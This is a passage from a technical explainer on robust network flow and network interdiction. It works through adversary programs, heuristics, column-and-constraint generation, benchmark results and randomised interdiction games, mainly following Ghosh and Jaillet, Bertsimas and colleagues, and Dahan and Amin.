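> for every edge e from node i to node j: b_e + c_e ≥ a_j − a_i
>
> for every edge e: d_e + h_e ≥ (u_e − x_e) c_e
>
> sum of μ_e ≤ k, a_s = 0, a_t = 1, every μ_e is 0 or 1, and all prices ≥ 0

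Here n_e is the number of removed edges that have e downstream, so it is a sum of μ variables. The dual variables b_e and c_e correspond to the capacity and the planned load, while d_e and h_e correspond to the two limits on the switch.

This is another cut problem. An edge that crosses the cut counts for nothing if the adversary removes it, for its full capacity if it lies downstream of a removal, and for its planned load otherwise. When the administrator plans 6 units in the running example, with 3 on each B edge, the two kinds of attack compare as follows:

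| Edge removed | Cut through the A edges | Cut through the B edges | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 |
| B1 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 6 |

The objective contains products of unknowns, μ_e × b_e and the products in n_e × d_e. Since each μ_e is 0 or 1, each product is 0 or equal to the price. Solvers such as CPLEX and Gurobi can handle these two cases with special ordered sets, constraints that limit which variables may be nonzero together. Ghosh and Jaillet note that the adversary could also choose fractions for μ_e. For fixed prices, the objective is linear in μ, so some best attack still removes each edge completely or not at all. Allowing fractions does not eliminate the products, however, and the running time rises quickly with the size of the network and the budget.

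Evaluating every possible attack is impractical. Each one takes a single minimum-cost flow calculation, but a network with 1,000 edges has more than 10²³ sets of ten edges.

### When edges are worth more together

A natural shortcut is to remove edges one at a time, always choosing the one that adds the most damage. How well this works depends on how the damage from different edges combines. Damage is submodular if removing an edge never adds more damage after other removals than before them, and supermodular if it never adds less.

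When nobody can reroute the flow, the damage is submodular, because earlier removals may already have interrupted some of an edge's traffic. By a classical theorem on submodular functions, the one-at-a-time method therefore causes at least 63% of the greatest possible damage. In the example with edges L, R and C, the method starts with C and destroys 5 of the 6 units.

Ghosh and Jaillet show with two examples that the damage is neither submodular nor supermodular when the administrator can use spare capacity. Both use a network with eight numbered nodes and 11 edges, but with different flows and capacities, and both consider the removal of the edge from node 3 to node 7:

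| Example | Edges already removed | Additional flow lost |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2→6 | 0 |
| First | 2→6 and 4→5 | 2 |
| Second | None | 3 |
| Second | 2→6 | 0 |

In the first example, the interrupted flow can detour through node 6. If the edge from 4 to 5 is also missing, its flow needs the same spare capacity on the edge from 6 to 8, and 2 units no longer fit. The additional damage grows, so the damage function is not submodular. In the second example, removing only the edge from 3 to 7 loses all 3 units it carries. If the edge from 2 to 6 is already gone, all 3 units can reach t by another route, so the additional damage shrinks and the function is not supermodular either.

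The running example has both properties when the administrator plans 6 units of flow. Removing B2 first has no effect, because B1 can carry all the flow, but removing B2 after B1 stops all 6 units. Removing A1 first stops 2 units, but removing it after both B edges has no further effect.

The one-at-a-time method can therefore fail badly. With k = 2, it first removes an A edge, because removing a single B edge achieves nothing. It then removes a second A edge for the same reason, and 2 units still arrive. The best attack removes both B edges and stops all the flow.

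### Two faster ways to find an attack

Ghosh and Jaillet still use this greedy method, with a change that saves many calculations. The flow an edge currently carries is an upper limit on the additional loss from removing it. The algorithm evaluates edges in descending order of this limit and stops when the largest loss found so far is at least as high as the next edge's limit. It then removes the edge with the largest loss, updates the flow and starts again. In the running example, it first evaluates the B edges, which carry 3 units each. Removing one of these causes no loss. Then it evaluates A1, whose removal causes a loss of 2. The other A edges carry 2 units each, so it can stop after three evaluations instead of five.

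Their other heuristic splits the network:

1. Divide the nodes at random into two halves, one with s and one with t.
2. Give the first half an artificial sink and the second half an artificial source. An edge from the first half to the second becomes an edge into the artificial sink and another out of the artificial source. Ignore edges in the opposite direction.
3. Solve the adversary's program in each half with half of the budget, and add the removed edges to a list of candidates.
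4. Repeat with new random divisions until the list is long enough or a set number of rounds has passed.
5. Solve the program for the whole network, but allow it to remove only edges on the list.

Neither heuristic is always better, so Ghosh and Jaillet run both and keep the more damaging attack. On a network with 50 nodes and a budget of 10, the partition method found the better attack in eight of eleven rounds. It took between 107 and 823 seconds per round, while the greedy method never took more than 33 seconds.

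On smaller networks, where the exact attack is computable, Ghosh and Jaillet measured two kinds of error. They compared heuristic attacks with the best attack on the same flow. They also used the heuristics throughout the planning process and then exposed the final flow to the best attack:

| What varied in the test series | Average shortfall of the attack | Average shortfall of the resulting flow |
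|---|---|---|
| Number of nodes | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Number of edges | 4.5% | 9.7% |
| Attack budget | 5.1% | 9.4% |

On average, the flows fell further short of the optimum than the attacks did. These averages come from a few random networks per setting, and the heuristics could not be checked this way on the large networks they are meant for.

An administrator who relies on a heuristic attack can also overestimate what the flow guarantees. The guarantee is the minimum over all attacks, so no single attack can leave less than that. In the running example with k = 2, the greedy attack leaves 2 units, but the true guarantee is 0. Ghosh and Jaillet's planning algorithm normally uses the adversary's result as a lower bound on the best guarantee, and they warn that with heuristic attacks, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds may never meet. The administrator needs a proven lower bound on what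 any attack leaves. An integer-programming solver maintains such a bound as it searches, so the administrator can use it even if the solver stops before finding the best attack.

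## Planning against simulated attacks

A method that finds the best attack on a given flow can also help the administrator choose a better flow. Ghosh and Jaillet use it in a loop in which the administrator plays both sides of the game before sending anything:

1. Find the plan with the best worst-case result against the attacks on a list. At first, the list contains only the "attack" that removes nothing.
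2. Find the adversary's best response to this plan.
3. If the response leaves less than step 1 promised, add it to the list and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

Step 1 gives an upper bound on what any plan can guarantee, and step 2 gives a lower bound. The loop ends when the bounds are equal.

The list can stay short because most attacks are pointless. For example, if the adversary has already removed every edge into a node, removing an edge out of it does no further damage. One network that Ghosh and Jaillet tested has 163 nodes and 399 edges, so there are about 82 billion ways to remove five edges, but the loop found the best plan in 66 seconds. None of their test problems needed more than 20 rounds.

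### The administrator's program

Once an attack is on the list, the administrator knows which edges it removes and which edges it opens to extra flow. The switches μ and π from the adversary's program are therefore fixed numbers, and no unknowns multiply each other. The administrator chooses one plan x and, for every listed attack i, a separate flow y^i for the time after that attack:

> maximise λ
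>
> for every listed attack i: λ ≤ amount delivered by y^i − sum of p_e (x_e + z^i_e)
>
> x is a flow from s to t within the capacities
>
> for every i and every node other than s: inflow of y^i ≥ outflow of y^i
>
> for every i and every edge e: y^i_e ≤ u_e × (1 − μ^i_e)
>
> for every i and every edge e: y^i_e ≤ x_e × (1 − π^i_e) + u_e × π^i_e
>
> for every i and every edge e: z^i_e ≥ y^i_e − x_e
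>
> all amounts ≥ 0

Here λ is the plan's result against the worst attack on the list, and z^i_e is the extra flow on edge e after attack i. For the adaptive rule without costs, the administrator sets every π and p to 0, which limits each surviving edge to its planned load.

Each listed attack adds a complete copy of the network to the program. Under the adaptive rule, a list of 20 attacks on the earlier 60-edge chain requires 21 × 60 = 1,260 flow amounts, compared with about 300 million in the full program for k = 5.

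The list must include the attack that removes nothing, because otherwise λ would be unbounded in the first round. Under the spare-capacity rule, including this attack also rules out solutions that have no planned flow and depend on a listed attack to open the other edges.

### Three rounds on the running example

Under the adaptive rule, the loop can go as follows. The A edges carry 2 units each in every round.

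| Round | Removals on the list | Best plan against the list | Upper bound | Best response | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 6 through B1 | 6 | Remove B1 | 0 |
| 2 | B1 | 6 through B2 | 6 | Remove B2 | 0 |
| 3 | B1, B2 | 3 through each B edge | 3 | Remove B1 or B2 | 3 |

In round 3, the program must allow for the loss of either B edge, so it chooses the even split, which is the best adaptive plan from before. The loop ends after listing two of the five possible removals.

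Round 2 shows why the administrator has to remember earlier attacks. The plan would deliver all 6 units if the adversary removed B1, but none if it removed B2. If the administrator then planned only against the removal of B2, all the flow would go back to B1. The adversary would remove B1 again, and the two plans would alternate forever with a guarantee of 0.

Starting with the best plan doesn't shorten the process here. If the administrator starts with 3 units on each B edge, the guarantee is already 3, but the upper bound is still 6. If the adversary then removes B1, the administrator tries B2 alone in round 2 and returns to the even split in round 3. The last two rounds are needed only to prove that no plan guarantees more than 3.

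### Why the loop ends with the best plan

Let V be the highest worst-case result that any plan can guarantee. The program's optimal λ is an upper bound on V because the program includes only some of the attacks, and a plan's worst result over these attacks is at least as good as its worst result over all attacks. Adding an attack to the program can only lower the optimal λ or leave it unchanged.

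The lower bound is valid because an exact best response gives the current plan's guarantee, and V is the largest guarantee any plan can have.

Suppose the adversary's best response is already on the list. The program's constraints ensure that the plan achieves at least λ against every listed attack, including this one, so the plan guarantees at least λ. Since λ is at least V, the plan's guarantee and λ must both equal V. If the best response is not on the list, it is added. There are only finitely many attacks, so a best response must eventually be one already listed, and the loop then ends with an optimal plan.

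The administrator can also stop if the program returns a plan from an earlier round. The best attack on that plan is already on the list, so λ is the plan's true guarantee.

Ghosh and Jaillet write that the adversary's value rises over the rounds as the plans become more cautious. It does tend to rise, but it can also fall from one round to the next. After the lucky first guess above, the three plans guarantee 3, 0 and 3. In Ghosh and Jaillet's own run on a network with 50 nodes and a budget of 10, the stronger of the two heuristic attacks left the administrator 1,172 in the first round, when the plan ignored attacks, but only 1,012 in the second. No later plan beat the first until round 8, and the last plan, in round 11, reached 1,214. An administrator who may have to stop early should therefore keep the best plan found so far. The general version of the loop in *An inexact column-and-constraint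 generation method to solve two-stage robust optimization problems* (Tsang, Shehadeh and Curtis, 2022) keeps the best bound in this way. The difference between the upper bound and the best lower bound then limits how much better any other plan could be.

### When the proof no longer applies

The argument needs exact answers from both players. If the adversary's answer comes from a heuristic, the upper bound still holds, because the adversary could carry out every attack on the list. But the lower bound is no longer guaranteed, and the two bounds can meet at the wrong value.

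This can happen in the earlier example with k = 2, where the greedy method removes two A edges instead of both B edges. In the next round, no plan can do better than 2 against this attack, so the program may return the same plan. The greedy method then finds the same attack, and the loop stops at 2, although the plan guarantees no flow.

An inexact plan causes the opposite problem. The program above is linear and usually easy to solve, but it becomes harder if the goods must travel in whole units. If the solver stops early with a plan worth 90 against the list, when the best plan is worth 100, then 90 is not a proven upper bound on V. Tsang and colleagues let the loop continue with these provisional values. If the gap appears to have closed but the proven bounds are still too far apart, their method returns to the last round with a proven bound and solves it more precisely. They prove that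 the method ends after finitely many steps.

The administrator may not need an exact optimum. *A fast approximate column-and-constraint generation method for two-stage robust mixed-integer programs* (2025) proves that a percentage gap guaranteed against the listed attacks can also hold against all attacks. For example, if the solver guarantees that a plan is within 2% of the best one against the listed attacks, and no attack does more damage to it than the program predicted, the plan is also within 2% of the best one against all attacks.

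Even with exact answers, the list can become long. In the earlier network with twelve small edges into v and twelve large exits, under the adaptive rule with k = 1, the administrator can send all 12 units through any exit missing from the list, and the program will predict no loss. The adversary removes that exit, and the administrator tries the next. The upper bound can stay at 12 for twelve rounds before it drops to 11 in the thirteenth. At worst, the list contains every attack, and solving the full program once would have been faster.

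### Adding one constraint or a whole flow

The loop belongs to a family of methods called constraint generation, which start with a few constraints and add others as the current solution violates them. The simplest version adds one inequality per round. After the removal of B1 in round 1, the cut through the B edges shows that

> λ ≤ load on B2

The cut through the A edges gives a second inequality for the same attack: λ cannot exceed the total load on those edges. This inequality is redundant in this small network, because the A edges always carry at least as much as B2. But a network with 20 middle nodes has about a million cuts, and the administrator may need the inequalities from many of them.

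Ghosh and Jaillet's program instead adds all the variables and constraints of a new after-attack flow. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, a flow of value λ exists after the attack exactly when every cut has a remaining capacity of at least λ. Under the adaptive rule, one copy of the flow can therefore replace all the cut inequalities for that attack. The method is called column-and-constraint generation because each new variable adds a column to the program's table of coefficients. Zeng and Zhao introduced it in *Solving Two-stage Robust Optimization Problems by A Constraint-and-Column Generation Method* (2011). On a problem of placing facilities and shipping goods, it was about ten times as fast as older methods that add single inequalities.

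Simchi-Levi, Wang and Wei (2019), in *Constraint Generation for Two-Stage Robust Network Flow Problems*, compared the two approaches on networks. In their main tests, a firm decides how much to store at each warehouse, then learns the demand at each destination and ships the goods. The opponent chooses the worst demand within certain limits and doesn't remove any edges, so the running times say little about edge attacks, but the structure of the problem is the same. These are averages over 100 random networks of each size, without shipping costs:

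| Nodes | Rounds, one inequality each | Seconds | Rounds, one flow each | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.3 | 0.03 | 4.4 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 123 | 1.98 | 8.9 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 365 | 14.0 | 8.4 | 0.44 |
| 500 | 1,472 | 516 | 8.3 | 2.70 |

The number of rounds grows quickly with network size when using single inequalities, but hardly changes from 50 nodes onwards when using whole flows. Listing all the constraints in advance took 149 seconds for 50 nodes and was impractical for 100.

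A larger program in each round could cancel out this advantage. Simchi-Levi and colleagues expected that it might when the firm also has to decide which warehouses to open, because these yes-or-no decisions make the planner's problem much harder. But with 100 nodes, the method that adds whole flows took 72 seconds and 22 rounds, while the other took 4,849 seconds and 581 rounds. The slower method had accumulated so many inequalities that its program, which was supposed to be smaller, had become the larger of the two. The difference was modest in a test based on a ski parka maker, with only ten styles and ten factories, where adding whole flows reduced the number of rounds from about 43 to 13 and roughly halved the running time.

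Finding the worst case usually takes most of the running time. With shipping costs and 100 nodes, this step took 99.6% of the faster method's running time. *A Scalable Algorithm for Two-Stage Adaptive Linear Optimization* (2018) also describes it as the harder part, because the opponent's problem is nonconvex and a search can get stuck at a choice that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Simchi-Levi and colleagues use the structure of the network to write this problem compactly. On networks with 20 nodes, replacing their formulation with a general-purpose one left the number of rounds in the loop about the same but raised the average time from 0.02 seconds to 267 seconds.

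They also save time by stopping the solver once it finds a sufficiently bad scenario, since any scenario that breaks the current promise is worth adding. Similarly, an edge attack found by a heuristic is worth adding to the list if it leaves less than λ, even if a more damaging attack exists. The administrator needs an exact search only when the heuristics stop finding such attacks, to check that none remain. Ghosh and Jaillet use only heuristics on their large networks, so the plans for those networks lack this exact check.

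Lefebvre, Schmidt and Thürauf (2023) note in *Column Generation in Column-and-Constraint Generation for Adjustable Robust Optimization* that the method scales well when the decisions made after the attack are continuous, such as how much to send over each edge. Yes-or-no decisions, such as which valves to open, quickly make the programs too large to solve exactly. *Hypervolume-based column-and-constraint generation for bi-objective two-stage robust mixed-integer programs* (2026) adapts the method to two objectives, which could help an administrator who wants to see the trade-off between delivery and cost instead of combining them into one number.

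### How much the plan gains in tests

Ghosh and Jaillet compared the plan from their loop with four others:

| Rival plan | What it maximises | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow | Delivery, at the lowest cost | Nobody attacks |
| One-step plan | The result on the network after the best attack on the maximum flow | The adversary will make that same attack |
| Robust flow | Flow minus the loads of the k busiest edges | Interrupted flow is lost |
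| Capped flow | Flow minus k times the heaviest load | No edge can exceed its earlier load |

The one-step plan has the same mistake as round 2 of the running example. The capped flow comes from the capped program for unchangeable flows.

The first tests used random networks with capacities between 1 and 20 and costs between 0.01 and 0.1 per unit on each edge. The standard network had 20 nodes, an edge density of 0.8 and an attack budget of 5, and each setting had five random networks. Every plan then faced the adversary's best attack under the spare-capacity rule. Ghosh and Jaillet report how much flow was lost and how much better the loop's plan did than each rival after costs. They scale this gain as follows:

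> gain in % = 100 × (result of the loop's plan − result of the rival) / (largest capacity × k)

The denominator is the most that an attack on k edges could destroy, which is 20 × 5 = 100 in the standard setting. A gain of 4.8% there means 4.8 units, however much the network delivers in total, rather than a 4.8% increase in the result.

These are the average gains over each rival, in percent:

| Test series | Maximum flow | One-step plan | Robust flow | Capped flow |
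|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks, varying nodes | 4.8 | 25.4 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Small networks, varying density | 6.0 | 31.8 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| SNDlib networks | 4.8 | 43.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Large networks, varying nodes | 7.7 | 50.1 | 18.2 | 15.0 |
| Large networks, varying density | 8.2 | 47.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Large networks, varying budget | 10.4 | 38.1 | 21.1 | 17.6 |
| RMFGEN networks | 8.0 | 50.1 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

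On the small networks, no plan could have beaten the loop's, because it is the exact optimum for the measure that Ghosh and Jaillet use to compare the plans. The robust and capped flows are designed for other rerouting rules and ignore costs, and the capped flow is only an approximate solution even under its own rule. The comparison therefore shows the harm that a wrong assumption about rerouting can do, but not that those two methods are bad at their own task. In every series, the robust flow did worse on average than the maximum flow, which is planned without regard to attacks. Holding back flow to limit losses is wasteful if spare capacity would have recovered much of the interrupted flow anyway.

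The loop's plans use this capacity by putting large flows on edges whose traffic can be rerouted, so the adversary often does better by attacking edges with less flow. The edges it attacked carried 60% less flow on average than those it attacked under the maximum flow.

Lost flow is a less reliable measure, because a plan can avoid losses by sending no flow. The one-step plan often lost little flow but also delivered little, which explains its poor results after costs.

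The bounds met quickly on these networks. With 35 nodes, a density of 0.4 and a budget of 5, they met at 349 after 15 rounds, so the administrator can count on a result of at least 349 after any attack on up to five edges. With 20 nodes and a budget of 10, they met after 14 rounds.

#### Larger budgets

On the small networks, the maximum flow plan lost 20 units of flow at a budget of 1 and 150 at a budget of 10. The loop's plan never lost more than 40, and its losses stayed roughly level for budgets above 7. On larger networks with budgets from 2 to 20, the maximum flow plan lost between 100 and almost 900 units, while the loop's plan never lost more than 160 and its losses levelled off at a budget of about 14.

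As the budget grew, the advantage over most rivals increased in units, but the scaled gains fell because their denominator grew with the budget. On a network with a largest capacity of 50, a gain of 20 units is 20% for a budget of 2 but only 2% for a budget of 20.

Ghosh and Jaillet suggest using such curves for a first estimate of the adversary's budget. But a flat curve shows only that preparing for a stronger attack would not increase the lost flow much, not how many edges the adversary can actually reach.

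#### Benchmark and large networks

SNDlib is a public library of test networks for designing systems that survive failures. Ghosh and Jaillet ran the loop on 26 of its networks, with a budget of 5 or less. It took at most 81 seconds on 24 of them. The other two, for which they had to generate random capacities, took 41 and 53 minutes. On a network with 12 nodes and 50 edges, the loop's plan lost 118 units of flow and the maximum flow plan lost 3,657, but most differences were much smaller. Some of the lost-flow figures appear to be copying errors, because two different networks, pdh and pioro40, have identical figures for all five plans, and so do sun and ta1.

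For the large random networks, the standard case had 50 nodes, a density of 0.4, capacities up to 50 and a budget of 10. The last tests used seven networks from RMFGEN, a generator of maximum flow problems, with up to 500 nodes. Ghosh and Jaillet report the results after costs for these seven, which makes it possible to calculate the ordinary percentage improvement over the maximum flow. Here are four of them:

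| Nodes | Edges | Maximum flow | Loop's plan | Scaled gain | Ordinary improvement | Minutes per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 348 | 155.5 | 216.7 | 12.2% | 39.4% | 18 |
| 160 | 586 | 408.7 | 449.1 | 8.1% | 9.9% | 28 |
| 200 | 818 | 969.3 | 1,010.9 | 8.3% | 4.3% | 25 |
| 500 | 2,042 | 3,106.8 | 3,126.1 | 3.9% | 0.6% | 56 |

Planning against attacks helped most where ten edges carried a large share of the total flow. It could help only a little in the network with 500 nodes, because the adversary could stop only a small part of the flow whatever the plan. An improvement of 0.6% is also too small to be conclusive when the attacks come from heuristics, because using heuristics made the final plans 7% to 10% worse on average in the smaller tests.

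## The value of moving second, and of randomising

In the running example, an adversary who moves first removes an A edge, because if a B edge were removed, the administrator could send all 6 units through the other B edge. The B edges are a good target only if the administrator doesn't know which of them will fail.

Suppose the adversary tosses a coin to choose whether to attack B1 or B2. The administrator knows about the coin but has to commit to a flow before it lands. Under the adaptive rule, losing either edge leaves the flow planned for the other, so on average half of the planned flow arrives, which is at most 3 units. No other random attack can do better, because the plan with 3 units on each B edge delivers at least 3 whatever the attack.

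| Order of play | Adversary's best choice | Average delivery |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary removes an edge, and the administrator sees which | An A edge | 4 |
| The adversary announces probabilities, the administrator commits to a flow, and then chance picks the edge | B1 or B2, with probability 1/2 each | 3 |
| The administrator commits to a flow, and the adversary sees it | The busier B edge | 3 |

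Bertsimas and colleagues call the game with the coin "randomised network interdiction". Its values are averages, so they don't capture all the risk. For example, sending everything through B1 also delivers 3 units on average against the coin, but the actual result is either 6 or 0.

### Why a random attack can match an informed one

The two 3s in the table illustrate a general result. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that, for every network and every k, the best random attack leaves exactly as much flow as an adversary who sees the best adaptive flow before choosing an attack.

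Let f(μ, x) be the amount that arrives when the administrator plans the flow x, the adversary removes the set μ, and the administrator reroutes under the adaptive cap. For any fixed attack, f is concave in x, so the average of two plans delivers at least the average of what they deliver separately. This is because if one plan leaves room for a flow y after the attack and another leaves room for y′, the average plan leaves room for the average of y and y′.

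The proof is a chain of equal values, in which a mixed flow is a random choice among finitely many flows:

> min over mixed attacks, max over flows
>
> = min over mixed attacks, max over mixed flows
>
> = max over mixed flows, min over mixed attacks
>
> = max over mixed flows, min over definite attacks
>
> = max over flows, min over definite attacks

The first line is randomised interdiction and the last is the adaptive problem. Going down the chain:

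- Letting the administrator randomise changes nothing, because concavity makes the average of several flows at least as good as a random choice among them.
- Wald's minimax theorem lets the players swap places once both can randomise. It needs only one side to have finitely many choices, and there are finitely many sets of k edges.
- An adversary who responds to a known mixed flow doesn't need to randomise, because an average over several attacks cannot be lower than the result of the best one.
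- Concavity again lets the administrator replace the mixed flow with its average.

In the last step, Bertsimas and colleagues appeal to the concavity of the worst-case value, which isn't quite enough. Sending all 6 units through B1 or all 6 through B2 has a worst-case value of 0. But if the administrator tosses a coin between these plans and the adversary knows only the probabilities, 3 units arrive on average. Concavity of the worst-case value guarantees only that the average plan delivers at least 0 units, not at least 3. The step works because f is concave for each fixed attack, so the average plan does at least as well as the coin toss against every attack.

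### When secrecy helps the administrator

An administrator in the adaptive model can therefore publish the planned flow without lowering its guarantee. Hiding the plan or choosing it at random gains nothing against an adversary who picks the best random attack, though it may still help against one who picks a worse one.

The argument holds whenever the number of attacks is finite and the result is concave in the plan. Ghosh and Jaillet's spare-capacity model meets both conditions, because the result after each attack comes from a linear program whose limits depend linearly on the plan. In the running example without costs, the model's value is 4, the same as for definite interdiction, so the adversary gains nothing from randomising or moving second.

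Averaging fails when the goods or the routes are indivisible. Suppose the administrator must send 2 units together and cannot reroute them. If the adversary sees their route, nothing arrives. If the administrator tosses a coin to choose between B1 and B2, and the adversary knows only the probabilities, 1 unit arrives on average. An administrator who could split the shipment would also get 1 unit through by sending half along each B edge, even if the adversary saw the routes.

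Randomising can also make up for the loss from having to send whole units. In the earlier variant where A3 has a capacity of 1, the administrator can guarantee 2.5 units if the goods are divisible, but only 2 if they must be sent in whole units. Tossing a coin to decide whether to send 3 units on B1 and 2 on B2, or the reverse, brings the average back to 2.5.

*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) describes a similar restriction for a defender who places sensors. The defender draws one complete configuration at random and cannot install a fraction of a sensor. In one of the paper's examples, the defender's equilibrium strategy is to choose each of two configurations with probability 1/2.

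### How large the differences can be

The equality also holds when interrupted flow is lost. The best random attack then reduces the surviving flow, on average, to the worst-case value of the maximum robust flow. For any given attack, the surviving amount is linear in the path flow, so the average of several flows does exactly as well as a random choice among them.

Whether the administrator can reroute makes no difference against a definite attack that comes first, since nothing is yet on its way. It can matter against a random one. Consider a network with twelve edges of capacity 1 and one edge of capacity 18 from s to v, followed by three exits of unlimited capacity from v to t. With k = 2, all three values differ:

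| Game | Adversary's best attack | Average delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Definite attack first | The large edge and one small edge | 11 |
| Random attack, adaptive rule | Two exits at random | 10 |
| Random attack, interrupted flow lost | The large edge and one exit at random | 8 |

With rerouting, the administrator sends 30 units, 10 through each exit. If the adversary removes the large edge and an exit, the other exits can carry all 12 units from the small edges. Without rerouting, a third of those units are lost with the exit.

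Bertsimas and colleagues bound the ratios between these values:

| Ratio | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Definite interdiction / adaptive value | k + 1 |
| Definite interdiction / path value | k + 1 |
| Adaptive value / path value | k |

The path value is the amount of flow that the maximum robust flow guarantees. All three bounds are tight, meaning that some networks come arbitrarily close to them.

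The proof compares the other values with that of the capped program, which is the lowest. Let λ be the best cap, or the largest if there is a tie, and let F be the flow it allows, so the program's value is F − kλ. A slightly lower cap would be no better, so some cut that is full under the cap has at least k edges carrying λ. A slightly higher cap would be worse, so some full cut has fewer than k edges with capacities above λ. Removing those edges leaves a cut with a capacity of at most F, so the best definite attack leaves a flow of at most F.

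If F is at most (k + 1) times the program's value, the proof is complete. Otherwise, F is less than (k + 1)λ, so the cut with at least k edges carrying λ has exactly k of them. Removing these k edges leaves a flow of F − kλ, and a deterministic attack is then as good as any other.

The ratio approaches k + 1 when many small edges lead into v and k + 1 exits of unlimited capacity lead out. With k = 4 and 100 incoming edges of capacity 1, the best definite attack leaves 96 units, while removing four of the five exits at random leaves 20 on average.

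For the ratio between the adaptive and path values, take k = 2 and 100 edges of capacity 1 from s to v, followed by two unlimited exits from v to t. Add a node w, with an edge of capacity 200 from s to w, one of capacity 100 from w to v, and an unlimited one from w to t. The adaptive administrator can guarantee 99 units by filling every edge from s and putting 100 units on each exit of v. If the edge from s to w and one exit fail, the other exit can take everything from the small edges. Without rerouting, the guarantee is only 50. (For larger k, the edge from w to v needs a capacity of 100 × (k − 1). The capacity that Bertsimas and colleagues give in their text works only for k = 2.)

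The bound of k also requires plans without circular flow. In the earlier network where circular flow kept pipes available, the adaptive value was 3 and the path value was 2, so the ratio was 3/2 even though k = 1. With circular flow, the ratio still cannot exceed k + 1.

Randomising helps the adversary, but it can make the best attack harder to compute. For k = 1, the adversary can drop the whole-number requirement from Wood's integer program and read μ_e as the probability of removing edge e. For k = 2, the best deterministic attack is still easy to find, but the best random attack is NP-hard to find when interrupted flow is lost. Matuschke finds this contrast surprising, because allowing randomisation usually makes an optimisation problem easier.

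### When each removal has a price

A fixed budget isn't the only way to limit an attacker. In the simultaneous game of Dahan and Amin, the adversary may remove any number of edges but pays for each one. Interrupted flow is lost, and the payoffs are

> administrator: flow delivered − cost of sending the planned flow
>
> adversary: flow lost − cost of the removed edges

Each player's costs are relative to the value that the player places on one unit of flow. For instance, if the administrator values a unit more, the relative cost of transporting it falls.

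The players look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Adding the cost of the attack to the administrator's payoff, and the transport cost minus the planned flow to the adversary's, makes the game zero-sum. Each added term depends only on the other player's choice, so it doesn't affect either player's best response.

Dahan and Amin solve the game for networks in which some cheapest maximum flow uses only routes of the same cost and no other route is cheaper. They also assume that removing an edge costs an amount proportional to its capacity. Dahan, Amin and Jaillet (2018), in *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games*, drop both assumptions for networks without directed cycles. If removing edge e costs d_e, the administrator's average flow in equilibrium solves

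> maximise the sum of x_P × (1 − cost of P) over all routes P
>
> for every edge e: flow on e ≤ capacity of e
>
> for every edge e: flow on e ≤ d_e
>
> all x_P ≥ 0

This is a minimum-cost flow problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly. The flow on each edge e is limited to d_e because an edge that carries more is worth attacking.

The dual program gives each edge a price y_e for its capacity and a price q_e for the limit d_e:

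> minimise the sum of (capacity of e × y_e + d_e × q_e) over all edges e
>
> for every route P: sum of (y_e + q_e) over the edges of P ≥ 1 − cost of P
>
> all y_e and q_e ≥ 0

In equilibrium, q_e is the probability that the adversary removes edge e.

Suppose that in the running example each edge costs 0.1 per unit to use and 2.5 to remove. The administrator then sends 5 units, 2.5 on each B edge, and the adversary removes each B edge with probability 0.8. A unit costs 0.2 to send and arrives with probability 0.2, so the administrator has no reason to send more or less. The adversary also breaks even, paying 2.5 to stop 2.5 units. Changing the costs gives:

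| Transport cost per edge | Cost of removing an edge | Planned flow | Probability of losing each B edge | Average delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Less flow arrives in the row with the lower transport cost. Dahan and Amin find the same effect in their game, where less flow arrives on average when the administrator values delivery more. Such an administrator would send extra flow unless the adversary attacked more often.

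When transport has a cost, no equilibrium includes an attack that is certain to happen. If the adversary were certain to remove an edge, the administrator wouldn't pay to send anything over it, and removing it would no longer be worth the cost of the attack. The only equilibria without randomness are therefore those with no attack, as in the last row.

Committing openly can even be an advantage in this game. With removal costs of 2.5, the administrator could announce a flow of 2.49 units on each B edge. An adversary who saw this would lose money on any attack, so 4.98 units would arrive, for a net result of about 4. In the simultaneous game, the administrator's net result is 0. The announcement works only if it is binding, because an administrator who expected no attack would prefer to send 6 units. The equivalence with a zero-sum game doesn't hold when the administrator commits first, because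 the cost of the attack affects what a leader can achieve, even though it is irrelevant to best responses.

### From edge probabilities to attacks

The dual program determines how often the adversary should remove each edge, but not which edges to remove together. The combination matters when a route contains more than one edge that the adversary might remove. Suppose that removing an A edge costs 1.5 and removing a B edge costs 2.25, so that removing all the A edges costs as much as removing both B edges. One optimal dual solution then gives each A edge a probability of 0.5 and each B edge 0.3. To keep the administrator from sending more, the adversary must interrupt every route with probability 0.8. If it chose edges independently, it would interrupt a route with probability only 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65, because it would sometimes remove both of the route's edges. The adversary has to avoid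 this overlap on all routes at once.

Dahan and colleagues prove that a suitable distribution always exists on networks without directed cycles, provided the edge probabilities along each route add up to at least the probability required for that route. Their algorithm finds the routes where the sum exactly equals the requirement, since removing two edges of such a route at once would leave it short. It takes the first edge on each of these routes that still needs some probability, assigns as much probability as possible to removing those edges together, and repeats with what is left. The number of steps grows polynomially with the size of the network.

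Matuschke (2022), in *Decomposition of Probability Marginals for Security Games in Max-Flow/Min-Cut Systems*, gives a simpler construction that also works on networks with cycles:

1. Give each edge the length q_e + m_e, where m_e is its transport cost plus its capacity price y_e. By the dual constraints, every route has a length of at least 1.
2. Find the shortest distance a_e from s to the start of each edge. If a_e + q_e exceeds 1, lower a_e to 1 − q_e.
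3. Draw one number τ at random between 0 and 1, and remove every edge with a_e ≤ τ < a_e + q_e.

In the example, each A edge starts at distance 0 and each B edge at 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6:

| Random number τ | Edges removed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | A1, A2 and A3 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | None |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | B1 and B2 |
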